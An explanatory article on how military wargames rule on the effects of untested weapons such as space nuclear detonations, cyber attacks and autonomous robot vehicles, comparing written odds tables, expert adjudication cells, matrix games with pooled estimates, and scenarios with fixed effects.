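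The Space Force has held a wargame to test its reserve scheme for calling on companies in a crisis. An official quoted by Space Systems Command wanted to know whether companies would owe the military priority or exclusive service, and whether they would owe it for three months, six months or a year. An umpire needs those answers to judge how quickly Blue recovers.

Recovery also depends on how much warning Blue gets. With a day's notice, it could move satellites, send up patrol aircraft or hold back the bombers. But James pointed out that a weapon may already have been in orbit for months or years without anyone knowing what it was for. In that case, the umpire's guess about warning time may matter more than the roll for the attack.

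### The space games of 2026

The hardest case for an umpire is probably a nuclear explosion in orbit. US Space Command ran a game on this, called Apollo Insight, on 23 March 2026. More than 60 companies and four allied governments took part. Defense One's *A Russian space nuke was focus of US wargame, Space Command says* (2026) reports that the command did not disclose the findings. According to the invitation from U.S. Space Command (2026), the players began with the detonation, then worked backwards through the period before it and the warning signs to present conditions. Because the game started with the detonation, nobody had to rule on whether the attack would succeed.

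An umpire still has to decide what a nuclear explosion in space does, and when. Defense One quotes the Secure World Foundation's description of two waves of losses. Satellites in the line of sight of the explosion would fail first, and others would fail over days, weeks or even months as trapped radiation wore down their electronics. The umpire would therefore need a timetable of failures covering many moves, and players would be making plans that relied on satellites that were already failing.

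The Mitchell Institute, an American think tank on air and space power, had used a similar event two months earlier, at a workshop for more than fifty experts. *Space Superiority Through the Spectrum of Conflict* (Galbreath, Reeves and Pumroy, 2026) describes five rounds of incidents, from a Chinese satellite towing away a European one to a nuclear explosion that disabled hundreds of satellites at once and threatened several hundred more within days. The designers specified each "achieved effect" but not how the attacker had caused it. This kept the workshop unclassified but ruled out a close look at particular weapons and responses.

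The teams were told what had broken but often still could not choose a response. They frequently named a lack of information as the main obstacle. They wanted to know who was responsible, which systems were affected and whether the attacker had meant to cause that much harm. The workshop is useful evidence of how experts react to losses in space, but not of whether those losses were realistic, because the designers chose them.

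Sanes writes in *Forging the Future of Space Warfare* that the Space Force's own games often rely on detailed simulations. In early 2025 about thirty people played the first of a series called Chalkydri, which compared ways of organising command in space. They spent a day in discussion, a day playing the roles of different headquarters, and a day passing orders over secure chat networks as real units would. Sanes reports that the findings are shaping the service's plans but does not give them. A game of this kind could improve the bomber example's estimate that a picture takes 10 minutes to arrive, by measuring how long the message takes to get through. The umpire would also need to know what was happening in the rest of the war to decide whether the ship is still there.

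## The case for writing rules and tables

An umpire with no data on a weapon has to guess what it does. The case for written rules is that they record the guess before play begins, when nobody knows which side it will help.

If a table gives a new kind of jammer a 40 per cent chance of working, both sides get the same odds. An umpire who rules on each use as it comes up may unknowingly favour the team that explains its plan better, or the team that is losing. Craig Koerner explained at a Naval War College meeting, summarised by Burns and colleagues, that every team in the Halsey games can open the same tables. A Red player who thinks 40 per cent is too high can therefore object before the game, when the objection can't be a reaction to losing.

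Written rules also connect results to players' decisions. Will Startin, who designs the Navy Warfare Development Command's email games, told the meeting that there has to be "some enforcement of causality". If a rule lowers the jammer's odds from 40 to 20 per cent beyond 50 kilometres, a player who risks moving closer gets the higher odds every time. An umpire working from memory might count the distance on one move and forget it on the next. Startin's umpires use experts as well as models, but they want to be able to show players the assumptions and source documents behind each result.

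People outside the game can also check a written table, which they cannot do with a ruling that existed only in an umpire's head. An engineer can explain why a figure of 40 per cent is wrong, and the staff can then replay the battle at 20 per cent to see whether anything changes.

### Building a table for an untested weapon

OpAnalytics' *Rule Areas* describes some games that use dice and lookup tables, and others whose rules are mostly algorithms and databases. Someone has to supply the numbers for both kinds. Lieutenant Colonel Tom Flounders, whose office at Army Futures Command runs wargames about future wars, told the Naval War College meeting that his staff first analyse a new technology and the ways each side could counter it, then work out which rules have to change.

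Take an armed robot vehicle that hunts tanks and that no army has used in war. Nobody can measure its probability of kill, but designers can break an attack into steps and look for evidence on each. The figures here are invented:

| Step | Evidence | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches a firing position | Trials: 18 successes in 20 runs | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Keeps working despite jamming | Analogy with earlier drones | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
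| Recognises the tank | Engineers' estimate | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Destroys it with a missile | Tests of an existing missile | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Whole attack | The four figures multiplied | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.51 |

**Trials** give the first row. Eighteen successes in twenty is 90 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate could easily be from about 68 to 99 per cent. The trial ground also had no shell holes and nobody was shooting, so the designers treat 0.9 as the best case and lower the figure from there.

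The second row comes from **an analogy**, and people will argue about which one to use. A drone that a pilot steers by radio fails when it loses the signal, while a robot that steers itself might keep going. Designers who compare the robot to older drones may be too pessimistic, but if they ignore those drones, they are relying on the manufacturer's claims.

**An engineering estimate** fills the third. Engineers can calculate how many pixels a tank covers at two kilometres and test the recognition software on photographs. They will find it harder to predict how well the software works when Red hangs branches and old carpets over its tanks.

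Sometimes a system's design suggests a rule. Breaking Defense (2019) describes an army platoon of soldiers, drones and ground robots whose coordinating AI would run on several small servers spread among the vehicles, so that the others could continue if the enemy destroyed one. A game designer could write a rule that the platoon fights on after losing a server. That rule would be based on what the engineers intend, and only a trial could show whether the system works that way.

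Multiplying the figures works only if each one is the chance that a step succeeds once the earlier steps have succeeded. The bottom row then gives an average of about half a tank for ten robots at the low end, two in the middle and five at the high end. The estimates are unlikely to all be too high unless their errors share a cause, such as a single manufacturer having supplied them all.

The designers can also change one row at a time, keeping the others at their middle values. Changing the jamming estimate moves the result from 11 to 33 per cent. The recognition estimate moves it from 16 to 28, and the estimate for reaching a firing position moves it from 18 to 26. If there is money for one more trial, it should be run under jamming.

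A computer can check the finished table by running the same attack many times with fresh random numbers, which is called Monte Carlo simulation. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory did this before its game Ender's Shadow to make sure the Naval Strike Missile and other equipment matched their specifications. This catches mistakes in the game's arithmetic, but if the specification is too generous, the simulated missile will also be too good.

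### Carrier aircraft between the world wars

The best-known success of this approach is the US Navy's preparation for carrier warfare. The Navy commissioned its first aircraft carrier, the converted coal ship *Langley*, in 1922 and its first two large carriers in 1927. Nobody had yet fought a battle between carriers, but students at the Naval War College were already using them in wargames. The staff had to write rules for how many aircraft a carrier could operate, how quickly it could launch and land them, and what their bombs and torpedoes would do.

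Historians generally credit the games with drawing attention to how many aircraft a fleet could get into the air at once. Joseph Reeves, who studied at the college and then taught tactics there, took command of the battle fleet's aircraft in 1925. He pressed *Langley*'s crew to handle more planes and work faster, and the ship went from operating about a dozen planes to about forty. The college revised its rules as such results came in from the fleet, and later students played with carriers closer to the real ones.

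Writing the rules down helped because a ship's crew could check a launch rate in a rulebook with a stopwatch. But the Navy could check only some of the rules in peacetime. It could time a launch or count hits on a target ship, but it couldn't find out how pilots would bomb under enemy fire. So the revisions made the rules on handling aircraft more reliable than the rules on damage.

Designers today can copy this only if someone runs trials between games. If the owners of a secret cyber tool never test it in front of the designers, revising the tool's table will not make it any less uncertain.

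### The Halsey tables

Koerner said the Halsey programmes are trying to reproduce those interwar games. Halsey Alfa began in 2003, and a sister programme, Halsey Bravo, began in 2007 to game a war against a weaker opponent in the Middle East. About fifteen students work in the programme full time, and they fight the same two or three scenarios again and again to find the best plan for each side. The scenarios are set only one to three years ahead, so most of the weapons in them already exist.

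The umpires follow each attack through a chain in which one side finds a target, fixes its position, tracks it, aims, fires and checks the result. They assess every shot, some one at a time and others in groups. The tables they use are mostly spreadsheets. Besides exercises, weapons tests, intelligence assessments and earlier games, the tables draw on real operations and on campaign studies by analysts on the Joint Staff and the Navy staff. (The games run at the Secret level, so some of what the government knows stays out of the tables.)

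These sources are not equally good. A weapons test is a measurement, while an intelligence assessment of a Chinese missile may be an estimate from photographs and intercepted signals. A campaign study contains its own tables, which may be based on the same tests.

The results of earlier games, which the programme compiles in a "Master Combat Assessment Book", need the most care. Suppose the table gives a missile a 50 per cent chance of hitting, and in twenty games about half of the missiles hit. If somebody records that result in the book as experience, the next students will see two sources for the 50 per cent, even though the game result came from the table. Earlier games are better evidence of how people play, such as how often a commander holds missiles back for a second attack.

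Koerner said that after many games "certain recurring patterns" appear, and that the programme can identify a lot of things that will get a force killed quickly. That is believable for a war fought next year with existing weapons. But all the games share the same tables, so a pattern that shows up in every game could just as easily come from a mistake in the tables as from the nature of naval war. One way to check is to change the suspect figure and see whether the pattern survives.

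### Campaign models

A campaign has too many shots for people to look up one by one, so some wargamers use a computer model as the umpire. At the same meeting, Charles Starkey of the company Group W described one called the Synthetic Theater Operations Research Model (STORM). It simulates a war in the air, in space, on land and at sea, including supply, repairs, reconnaissance and weather. It uses random numbers, so the same orders can produce different results. Since 2017, players have been able to give it new orders at the start of each turn, which normally covers twelve hours of the war. The early version could resolve thirty days of ground combat, with up to ten brigades a side, in seconds.

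STORM models ground battles without simulating every tank. Army analysts first run a more detailed model of a 48-hour fight under given conditions and record which weapons destroyed what and how much ammunition they used. They use these results to calculate coefficients, numbers that describe how effective each weapon was against each target. STORM then uses the coefficients to work out losses when two other forces meet in similar conditions.

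Suppose the robot vehicle goes into the detailed model with a 0.22 chance of destroying a tank. That figure affects the simulated 48-hour fight, which affects the coefficients, which affect a month of war across a region. By then the guess about jamming is three models away from the result. Anyone can still inspect the figures, but few people reading the final briefing would know where to look.

Starkey's team also ran a thirty-game tournament in which expert wargamers played against people who had AI recommendations. In the first round, the unaided side lost 94 aircraft and the AI-assisted side lost one. The assisted players may have had much better tactics, or they may have found something that works in STORM but would not work in a war. Any fixed set of rules carries that risk, and it is greater when software is searching for ways to win. Somebody would have to ask pilots whether they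 would fly the winning plan to tell which explanation is right.

### Menus and cards for cyber attacks

For cyber attacks, designers often give players a menu of actions, each with a price and a rule for success. *CyberWar: 2025* is a published example. David Long and Christopher Mulch, both US Army soldiers, built it at the Naval Postgraduate School to teach officers the basics of cyber operations, and they describe it in Long and Mulch (2017), in *Interactive Wargaming CyberWar*. The menu has nine effects:

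| Purpose | Effects |
|---|---|
| Defend one's own network | Secure, expel, analyze |
| Attack | Acquire, manipulate, deny |
| Spy and prepare | Scan, exploit, implant |

All players choose their orders at the same time. Each effect has one cost to research and another to use, so players have to invest in advanced effects before they can order them. The rules also limit what players can see and reach through the links on the board. When orders conflict, the software calculates the result partly from a die roll, so the same opening can lead to different games. It uses separate procedures for clashes between two players and among several.

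The research costs in *CyberWar: 2025* counter the belief, which Curry found among players, that cyber weapons are always ready for use. A player who has spent nothing on preparation has little to attack with. Cards can teach a similar lesson, because a player who must discard a card after using it will think about when to use a tool that works only once.

The prices are not evidence about real attacks. Long and Mulch wanted balanced play among several people, and a designer who wants balance will raise the price of an effect that everyone keeps choosing. They also list further balancing of the effects, and rules for identifying an attacker and retaliating, as future work. A student can learn from the game that scanning comes before exploitation, but a planner would be misusing it to estimate how long it takes to get into an air-defence network.

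Rules can also get in the way of the lesson. War Room, the Army War College's online journal, warns that teaching games with strict rules can simplify a scenario so much that it is detached from reality, and that students can end up studying the rules instead of the subject. Long and Mulch addressed some of these problems by simplifying the game and moving it from a tabletop board to a web browser, where the software does the calculations.

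Larger games have the same difficulty with cyber attacks. The Army office that Flounders described uses the Marine Corps' Operational Wargaming System, in which one turn has ten steps and takes about six hours. He said the air and naval parts worked well, but the new cyber module had shortcomings his staff were still working on.

The Pentagon has tried to provide better numbers. The joint technical group that supplies effectiveness data for bombs and missiles has also worked on similar data for cyber weapons, which would let planners estimate the chance that a tool has a given effect on a given system. The group has not published a table that an unclassified game could use.

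### RAND's robot company

The research organisation RAND tried writing rules for AI itself. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues took a commercial tabletop game about ground combat and changed its rules and its figures for what happens when units fire at each other. They added robot combat vehicles, some remotely operated and some autonomous, and crewed vehicles with AI that helped the crew understand their surroundings. Participants then played a baseline game and an AI game, with an American company fighting a Russian one.

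Major Cory Wallace and Kevin Mills, two officials who worked on the Army's ground vehicles, set out the main rules in MilitarySpot's *Bringing Robotic Warfare Into Combat Formations* (2021). The games were set in the Baltic states in the 2030s, where a Blue rifle company with light and medium robots attacked a Red company in a hidden defensive position.

In the baseline game, Blue could control a robot only while the control vehicle had line of sight to it and Red was not jamming. Each control vehicle could handle at most two robots, which kept Blue from massing them against one position. In the AI game, the robots could move, find targets, identify them and fire without human help. Wallace and Mills quote RAND's report as saying that the autonomous vehicles "never failed to do what the players wanted".

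Tarraf and colleagues found that, compared with both autonomous robots and crewed vehicles, the remotely operated robots had serious disadvantages that an opponent could easily exploit. Players used the robots as armed scouts and often as bait. Reconnaissance and artillery were fairly limited in the games, so Red could stay where it was. Throughout the games, players discussed what the machines could and couldn't do, and changed how they used them as a result. The researchers concluded that games like this could help soldiers and engineers write realistic requirements for AI systems.

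Wallace and Mills called the comparison little more than a foregone conclusion. They had an interest in saying so, because they wanted the Army to put robots into its units before full autonomy was ready, but they were largely right. A robot that stops when it goes behind a hill will lose to one that never fails, and anyone who read the two sets of rules could have predicted that without playing. A writer in *Forbes* nevertheless took the result as a reason to choose either crews or fully autonomous machines and nothing in between.

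The use of robots as bait is better evidence because no rule required it. The players got the idea from having vehicles with nobody inside, and real commanders might well do the same if the robots were cheap enough to lose.

The dispute also supports the case for written rules. Wallace and Mills could attack RAND's result because they could point to the line-of-sight rule, the limit of two robots per vehicle and the machines that never failed. If an umpire had simply ruled that the remote robots did badly, Wallace and Mills would have had nothing to check. RAND did not test intermediate values, however. It could have let each vehicle control four robots, or had the autonomous ones misidentify one target in five, and looked for the point at which remote control became good enough. It also played only one game of each kind, so some of the difference might have come from luck or practice.

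### Precise numbers that are guesses

The main objection to tables for untested weapons is that they make guesses look like data. "The robot has a 22 per cent chance" sounds like a measurement, and the more detailed the game, the stronger that impression. A separate Breaking Defense report (2019) describes an Army wargame in which 400 players at thirteen sites commanded more than 16,000 simulated soldiers. The game modelled about 100 capabilities in detail, including robotic combat vehicles that the Army was still developing. Such a simulation can count exactly how many shells a future vehicle fires, even if the real vehicle never works.

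Wargamers who use numbers recognize the limits of those numbers. Phil Dupree of the Marine Corps laboratory told the 2022 meeting that a figure from a game is "meaningless" without an account of the context and of how tightly the staff controlled the experiment. Jeff Appleget of the Naval Postgraduate School reminds his students that wargames don't produce statistical data.

Defenders of tables reply that a range shows how uncertain a figure is, and that rerunning the game shows whether the uncertainty matters. Reruns now take less time. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes two groups of 16 student officers who used AI to play nine full turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand finished one or two. The computer also ran hundreds of random variations within each turn, and the article describes the result as equivalent to 900 turns.

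But those variations may show less than their number suggests, because running a turn a hundred times with the robot at 0.22 shows only how much luck can change the result. Somebody has to change the table to see what happens if the true figure is 0.06.

Changing the table and recalculating the results may not be enough, because players' decisions depend on the odds. Players who knew that their robots would succeed 6 per cent of the time might never have attacked, so the recalculated result could describe a battle that would not have happened. The staff would have to bring the players back to make their decisions again, which is easy with fifteen students who are there all term and very hard with 400 people at thirteen sites.

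The range also has to include the truth. The robot's table has a row for jamming because the designers thought of jamming. If Red would actually respond by painting its tanks to look like buses, no rerun will reveal it, because every version of the table leaves it out. The interwar college could discover such omissions through fleet exercises. There may be nothing comparable for a secret cyber tool or an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

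So the reply holds best when designers know what the important unknowns are and are asking how good a weapon has to be. Blue's decision whether to send bombers behind a cyber attack on Red's radars is an example. Suppose Blue loses one bomber if the radars go down and eight if they stay on, while a safer plan with the same chance of hitting the target loses four. If *p* is the chance that the cyber attack works, the bold plan loses *p* + 8(1 − *p*) bombers on average, which is less than four only when *p* is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

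If everyone's estimates lie between 60 and 90 per cent, Blue can choose the bold plan without settling on a figure, at least if it cares only about average losses. If they run from 10 to 90 per cent, the table isn't enough to decide between the plans. But it still narrows the vague question of what the cyber attack would do to whether it would work at least four times in seven, which somebody who knows about air-defence networks might be able to answer.

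## The case for expert judgement and argued odds

The table for the robot vehicle has no row for Red painting its tanks to look like buses. If a Red player does this, an umpire who follows the table has to ignore the paint, and the robots still recognise 70 per cent of the tanks. An expert who has never heard of such a trick can still ask whether the software looks for colour, shape or heat, and base the ruling on the answer.

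The designers of a wargame may not know which factors matter in a cyber attack or the use of an untested weapon, and any they miss will be absent from the adjudication table for the whole game. Experts can take a missing factor into account when it comes up during play.

In the talks that Burns and colleagues summarise, Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA recommends argument over models for future technology and new concepts, because nobody knows what parameters a model of them would need. He adds that people can spot connections no designer built in, and adapt better than models when a game moves from tactics to strategy. Tom Mouat, a British Army major who runs the UK's defence wargaming school, puts cyber attacks in an "unmeasurable" category along with politics, morale and humiliation in *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* (2025).

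The experts may still be wrong about the buses. But their ruling depends on what the player did, so players have a reason to try moves the designers did not foresee. Those moves may be the most useful result of a game about a new weapon.

### A private cell of experts

The Naval War College's big analytic games use closed adjudication by a cell of experts. Burns and colleagues report Pete Pellegrino's account of how the cell works.

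The experts usually sit in one room. The staff may group them by type of warfare, by country or region, or to represent the level of command just below the players. In some games, not all of the experts may see every secret, so the group has to split up. Orders arrive through software that works like email with maps. Where Blue's and Red's orders interact, the experts follow a set procedure to discuss them and reach a result. They combine the results into one account of the move before writing each side's report.

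Suppose such a cell had to rule on the tanks painted to look like buses. An engineer might point out that the robot's camera looks for hot engines as well as outlines. A tank officer might add that buses rarely cross fields in columns of thirty. The cell could rule that the robots miss the tanks until the tanks leave the road. Until then, Blue would learn only that the robots had found no tanks and an unusually large number of buses.

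Pellegrino thinks people are pretty good at recognising patterns and picking a plausible outcome, which is how a cell can turn hundreds of orders into a coherent story in two hours. But the players and umpires may never meet. If the engineer is wrong about the camera, a Blue player who knows better can't say so before the ruling.

### Open debate

Sepinsky would have the experts argue in front of the players. The players explain and defend what they meant to do. The experts add what they know and dispute one another's claims until they compromise on a plausible result. The players, having heard the reasons, base their next decisions on that result.

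In their Atlantic Council paper, Kollars and Schechter suggest something similar for cyber games. Umpires would talk openly with the players during the game, so a player who knows the network could correct the umpire on the spot.

The method suits small groups best, because everyone else has to wait while a few people argue about a detail such as one radar. Sepinsky also reports that players submit orders that do not match or lack detail, and that it can be hard to decide which orders to take first. He attributes most of this to players' limited knowledge, so choosing the right players matters.

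He replies to the objection that such rulings are imprecise by arguing that human error affects a wargame's accuracy far more. Even if the players are the real decision-makers, they may choose differently in a real war. If nobody can predict whether Blue's president would order the raid, it hardly matters whether the cyber attack has a 40 or a 50 per cent chance of working.

That reply works well for a game about presidents but poorly for a research game that compares two jammers, because the research game's sponsor has asked about the jammers. Sepinsky himself calls the reply an assertion, and he did not back it with a measurement.

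He also expects experts to reach agreement because people naturally trade and compromise. But a compromise can favour one side more than it seems to. Suppose one expert thinks a cyber attack will blind Red's radars for five minutes, another thinks it will last a day, and they settle on three hours. Blue's bombers need only half an hour, so the result is the same as if the second expert's estimate had been accepted. Asking how likely the attack is to last at least half an hour would have kept the disagreement visible.

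### Matrix games and pooled odds

In a matrix game, players argue why an action should work and the arguments set its odds. Turnitsa credits the idea to Chris Engle. In *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (2020), Mouat draws on his experience of running these games since 1988 to recommend six to eight roles, at least six turns, and no more than half an hour per turn. Each role gets one action per turn, which forces players to choose what matters most.

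Here is how Blue's attack on the radars might go:

1. Blue's player states an action, a measurable result and some reasons. Malware sent through the company that services Red's radars will blank the screens for half an hour during the raid. The company has remote access, and Blue broke into its computers last turn.
2. The other players give reasons why it might fail. Red's player says that Red cut off outside companies when the crisis began, and that radar crews can pass on targets by telephone.
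3. If nobody has a good objection, the action succeeds. Otherwise, everyone present writes down the odds of success without discussing them, including people who have no role in the game.
4. They all reveal their estimates at the same time. The facilitator combines them, and people can briefly discuss any that are far from the rest.
5. A die roll decides. If the action fails, the objections supply the explanation, which might be that Red had already cut off the company.

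The result becomes an established fact that players can use in later arguments. Mouat suggests turns of about two to four weeks for a cyber scenario, so that players prepare in one turn and attack in another.

Well-protected targets can need up to three successful arguments. How the facilitator divides an attack therefore matters, because three steps at 70 per cent each have only a 34 per cent chance of all working at the first attempt.

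Mouat used to set the odds with two six-sided dice. A player needed to roll 7 or more, which happens 58 per cent of the time, and each strong reason for or against moved the score by one. A single extra reason could raise the odds from 58 to 72 per cent, which favours players who can think of a lot of reasons. For serious policy games he now prefers pooled odds, which combine several people's separate estimates into one, because he wants to use the knowledge of everyone in the room.

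### From five estimates to one die roll

Suppose five people give Blue's attack a 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90 per cent chance of success. The median is the middle estimate, 40 per cent. The mean is their total divided by five, 48 per cent.

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a preprint that applies wargaming methods to the grading of AI systems' work, gives a formula for turning such odds into the minimum roll needed on a twenty-sided die: (100 − percentage)/5 + 1. For the median of 40 per cent, this gives 60/5 + 1 = 13, so Blue succeeds on eight of the twenty faces, or 40 per cent of rolls. For the mean of 48 per cent, 52/5 rounds to 10, so Blue needs 11 or more. This gives Blue a 50 per cent chance, because the die moves in steps of 5 per cent and can't match 48 exactly.

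Mouat prefers the median or the mode (the most common answer), partly because they are quicker to find than the mean. The example has no mode because all five answers differ. Epstein, drawing on Mouat, gives a more important reason to use the median, which is that it limits the effect of extreme estimates in a group of fewer than about twenty.

Suppose the person who said 90 believed 60 and was exaggerating to help Blue. The exaggeration raises the mean from 42 to 48 but leaves the median at 40. A dishonest estimate can still change the median if it moves from one side of it to the other. If the person who said 20 had dishonestly said 90 instead, the median would have risen to 60. Mouat therefore suggests that competitive players may have to sit out the vote on their own arguments, and that the facilitator should watch their direct rivals. If the 90 came from Blue's player and the 20 from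 Red's, leaving both out would still give a median of 40.

Using the median can also mean ignoring the one person who knows the answer. Whoever said 90 may have worked on the same model of radar. Using the mean instead would hardly fix this, since it moves the odds by only eight points. It is better to ask that person to explain their estimate, and perhaps vote again.

The staff should record all five estimates as well as the median. If all five people had said 40, Blue would have faced the same die roll, but the sponsor would have learned something different. In the earlier example of Blue's bombers, the bold plan was worth choosing only if the cyber attack had more than a 57 per cent chance of working. The median of 40 favours the safer plan, but two of the five people would have chosen the bold one, so the decision depends on who is right about the radars.

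A wide spread may also mean that people are answering different questions. The person who said 90 might have been thinking of screens going blank for a few seconds, while the person who said 20 might have been thinking of the full half-hour. This is why Blue has to state a measurable result at the start.

Giving the odds as numbers also helps, because two people can agree that an attack is "likely" and mean very different things. According to Mouat's slides, there is no adjective that most people take to mean a 30 per cent chance.

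But a narrow spread does not show that a ruling is sound, because five experts who have read the same mistaken report will agree closely. When Epstein had a panel of four AI systems rule on players' actions, the spread of their estimates did not indicate which rulings were fragile. People might do better, but there is no obvious reason to assume they would.

### Experience that nobody has

All three procedures assume that the experts know something useful. Pellegrino grants that much of their expertise comes from "peacetime conditions", while the rulings are about war. An officer who has run dozens of exercises against jamming may know how his crew behaves in training but may not know how it would behave in combat. Pellegrino also warns that umpires and players can be biased, especially in unfamiliar situations, which are the ones where a table is least likely to help.

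This weakens the case for judgement, but it strengthens the case for tables less than it might seem, because a table can also rely on judgement. The robot's table took its figure for recognising tanks from an engineer's estimate, and if the engineer didn't know, putting the guess in a table didn't make it more accurate.

It helps to ask experts only what they are likely to know. Mouat recommends an expert panel for technical questions, such as whether a type of hacking attack is possible, provided the panel can explain its reasons. He thinks role-play is a better guide than expert opinion to how people will respond to one another, and cites research by Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong on forecasting conflicts. So engineers could rule on whether malware reaches Red's radars, and the Red player could decide what to do if the radars fail.

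Experts also quarrel with players, which Pellegrino calls "SME-on-SME violence" (an SME is a subject-matter expert). Suppose Red moved its radar overnight without Blue knowing, so Blue's jammer was pointing at an empty hill. Blue's commander, who may have spent twenty years in electronic warfare, reads that the jamming had no effect and concludes that the umpires don't understand jammers. The umpires can't correct him without revealing that the radar moved.

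Sometimes the player may be right. Either way, Burns and colleagues report that some players disengage when they think the game is unrealistic. Pellegrino advises paying attention to the players' decisions and not the umpires' output. That is sensible if the game is about how a commander reacts to failed jamming, but his reaction is only worth studying if he believes the jamming failed.

### Confident voices

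Open argument reduces those suspicions but gives an advantage to people who argue well. Dstl's *Beyond the Matrix* (2023), a presentation by the British defence ministry's laboratory, warns that matrix games reward players for speaking clearly and confidently in front of a group. The most senior or most expert person can often push out other views. Mouat's slides list "Senior Officer Present" as an adjudication method.

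Confidence is also easy to mistake for knowledge. Jones points out in *Expressing Uncertainty*, a talk on wargames, that the odds in a matrix game depend partly on how well players express or hide their doubts. A Blue player who says "this will work" may get better odds than one who mentions that the malware has never run on this radar, although the second player has given the group more information.

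The main defence is to have everyone write down an estimate secretly and at the same time, so that a captain can't copy the general's number. If the group votes by show of hands instead, Mouat has the most senior people vote last. He also keeps the discussion short and stops interruptions, because too much talk before the vote can make a group less intelligent.

But the captain hears the general speak before giving an estimate, and Dstl cautions that pooling estimates can reinforce group-think even with cards for stating odds. The staff could test for this by collecting estimates twice, once after Blue states its action and again after the arguments. If everyone moves from 30 to 70 percent after the general speaks, the sponsor would want to know whether he gave them a new fact or just sounded confident.

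A varied panel helps because its members are less likely to make the same mistake. Five pilots may all misunderstand the radar's software in the same way, but a pilot, a programmer and a former radar operator will probably make different mistakes. Mouat wants each person to bring some private knowledge or an unusual reading of the facts, and says a mixture of backgrounds is not enough if everyone thinks alike.

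The evidence that crowds judge well has a gap when applied to wargames. Mouat relies partly on Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's work on forecasting, where people learn from seeing which of their predictions came true. Participants in a wargame never find out whether the attack on the radars really had a 40 per cent chance, so they can't learn from their mistakes and the staff can't tell whose estimates deserve more weight.

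A "not sure" option lets people admit that they have nothing to add. Without it, someone with no idea may write 50, which looks the same as an expert's estimate of even odds. Mouat offers the option in votes without dice. When an action wins narrowly, he treats its effect as marginal if many people are not sure. If hardly anyone is unsure, he takes the issue to be divisive and thinks the result could provoke a backlash.

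Those readings make sense for a new law or a peace offer, but uncertainty among the people in the room does not make malware less effective. For technical questions, the useful information is how many experts are unsure. If three of five experts are unsure about Red's radars, the facilitator can still roll a die using the other two estimates, but the staff should report that the ruling is based on only two experts' estimates.

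### Rulings that change from game to game

None of these measures makes rulings consistent. Dstl has found that umpires in matrix games can judge similar actions very differently, even within one game, because they have to interpret arguments so quickly. They may also record their reasons poorly, so analysts cannot work out afterwards how much the result depended on a particular assumption. If umpires give Blue's malware a 40 per cent chance of success on Monday and 65 per cent on Thursday, analysts can learn little about Blue's plans by comparing the two games.

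A log of rulings would help keep them consistent. If an umpire on Thursday can see that Monday's group settled on 40 percent and why, she can keep that figure or explain what has changed. After enough games, the log will start to look like a table of odds, with rows based on actions players have tried.

Dstl also warns that players and umpires "don't know what they don't know". This matters in a matrix game because an action succeeds if nobody objects. If the only person who knows that Red's radars run on a separate network is absent, Blue's attack may succeed without a dice roll. Games also drift towards subjects the players understand, so a group of pilots will probably focus the game on aircraft.

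Dstl still often uses matrix games, and values them for working out what a problem consists of and which factors affect it. Similarly, the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory normally uses debate in its "discover" games. Such a game can succeed even if the odds were wrong, for example if players discover that the outcome depends on the company that services the radars.

In 2021, Dstl began looking for another method for games that need to be repeatable. It developed *Contested*, which it describes as essentially a matrix game with rigid adjudication. Players choose from a long list of actions, and a booklet gives each action's possible effects and chance of success. The designers settled those entries beforehand, using expert judgement, peer review and many trial games. This gives the experts time to think and check one another's work, but they have to do it before they know what the players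 will try.

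## The case for fixing the effect and studying the response

Designers who set an action's odds before play, as in Dstl's *Contested*, can also set its result. In a game about Blue's cyber attack on Red's radars, they can announce that the radars have stopped working, or that the attack has failed, and watch what both sides do next. Ed McGrady proposes a version of this for cyber games.

The case for fixing the effect is strongest when a game is run to learn how people make decisions. A Red general whose radars have just failed faces the same choices whether the attack had a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of working. According to Burns and colleagues, Pete Pellegrino told the Naval War College meeting that anyone "focused on the adjudication output rather than player decisions" has an "eye on the wrong ball".

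Fixing the result also makes better use of a small number of games. Suppose the attack has a 10 per cent chance of working and the staff can run twenty games. If they roll a die each time, only about two games will show what Red does when its radars fail. If they fix the result, they can run ten games in which the attack works and ten in which it fails.

The staff can add the odds of the attack working after the games are over. Suppose Red escalates in 60 per cent of the games in which its radars fail and in 20 per cent of the others (both figures are invented). If *p* is the chance that the attack works, the overall chance of escalation is 0.6*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*). That gives 24 per cent when *p* is 0.1 and 56 per cent when *p* is 0.9. Someone with access to secret data can supply *p* a year later without recalling the players.

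### Effects announced on a card

Military exercises, unlike wargames, use real units and real networks, so a real cyber attack can stop the training. If hackers shut down a division's radios on the first morning, its medics and supply staff may lose a week of training. The exercise staff can instead give the commander a written notice, often called a white card, that the radios are out until noon. The commander then has to find another way to send orders, while everyone else continues training.

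The card guarantees that the commander practises coping with the loss, whereas a real attack might fail to cause it. But the division's technicians have nothing to find, because the radios still work. If the card mentions a cyber attack, the commander also doesn't have to work out the cause. A card that describes only the symptoms leaves the commander to do so.

The staff also choose the repair time. A commander who copes well until noon learns something about using couriers and spare networks, but the game doesn't test whether real technicians would have fixed the radios by then.

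### The same crisis with and without the weapon

Designers can tell players that their radars have failed and watch what they do, but the players might have done the same with working radars. To find out, designers can run the same scenario twice and change only whether the radars fail.

In *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) used paired games to study how officers respond when an enemy shoots down an aircraft. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each playing the planning staff of an American air operations centre. In the scenario, a missile had brought down a US reconnaissance aircraft over a friendly country. Four teams were told the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three were told it was crewed and that all four Americans aboard had died. The game began after the missile had hit, so no umpire had to decide whether it did.

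None of the teams that lost a drone launched an attack. They preferred diplomatic protests and limited steps such as armed escorts for later flights. All three teams that lost a crew planned air strikes, and most also sent troops into hostile territory to recover the bodies.

Lin-Greenberg considers the sample too small for statistical analysis, but a rough check is possible. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been only a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams that planned strikes were all playing the crewed version. The difference is therefore probably real, though seven teams are too few to estimate how large it would be among other officers.

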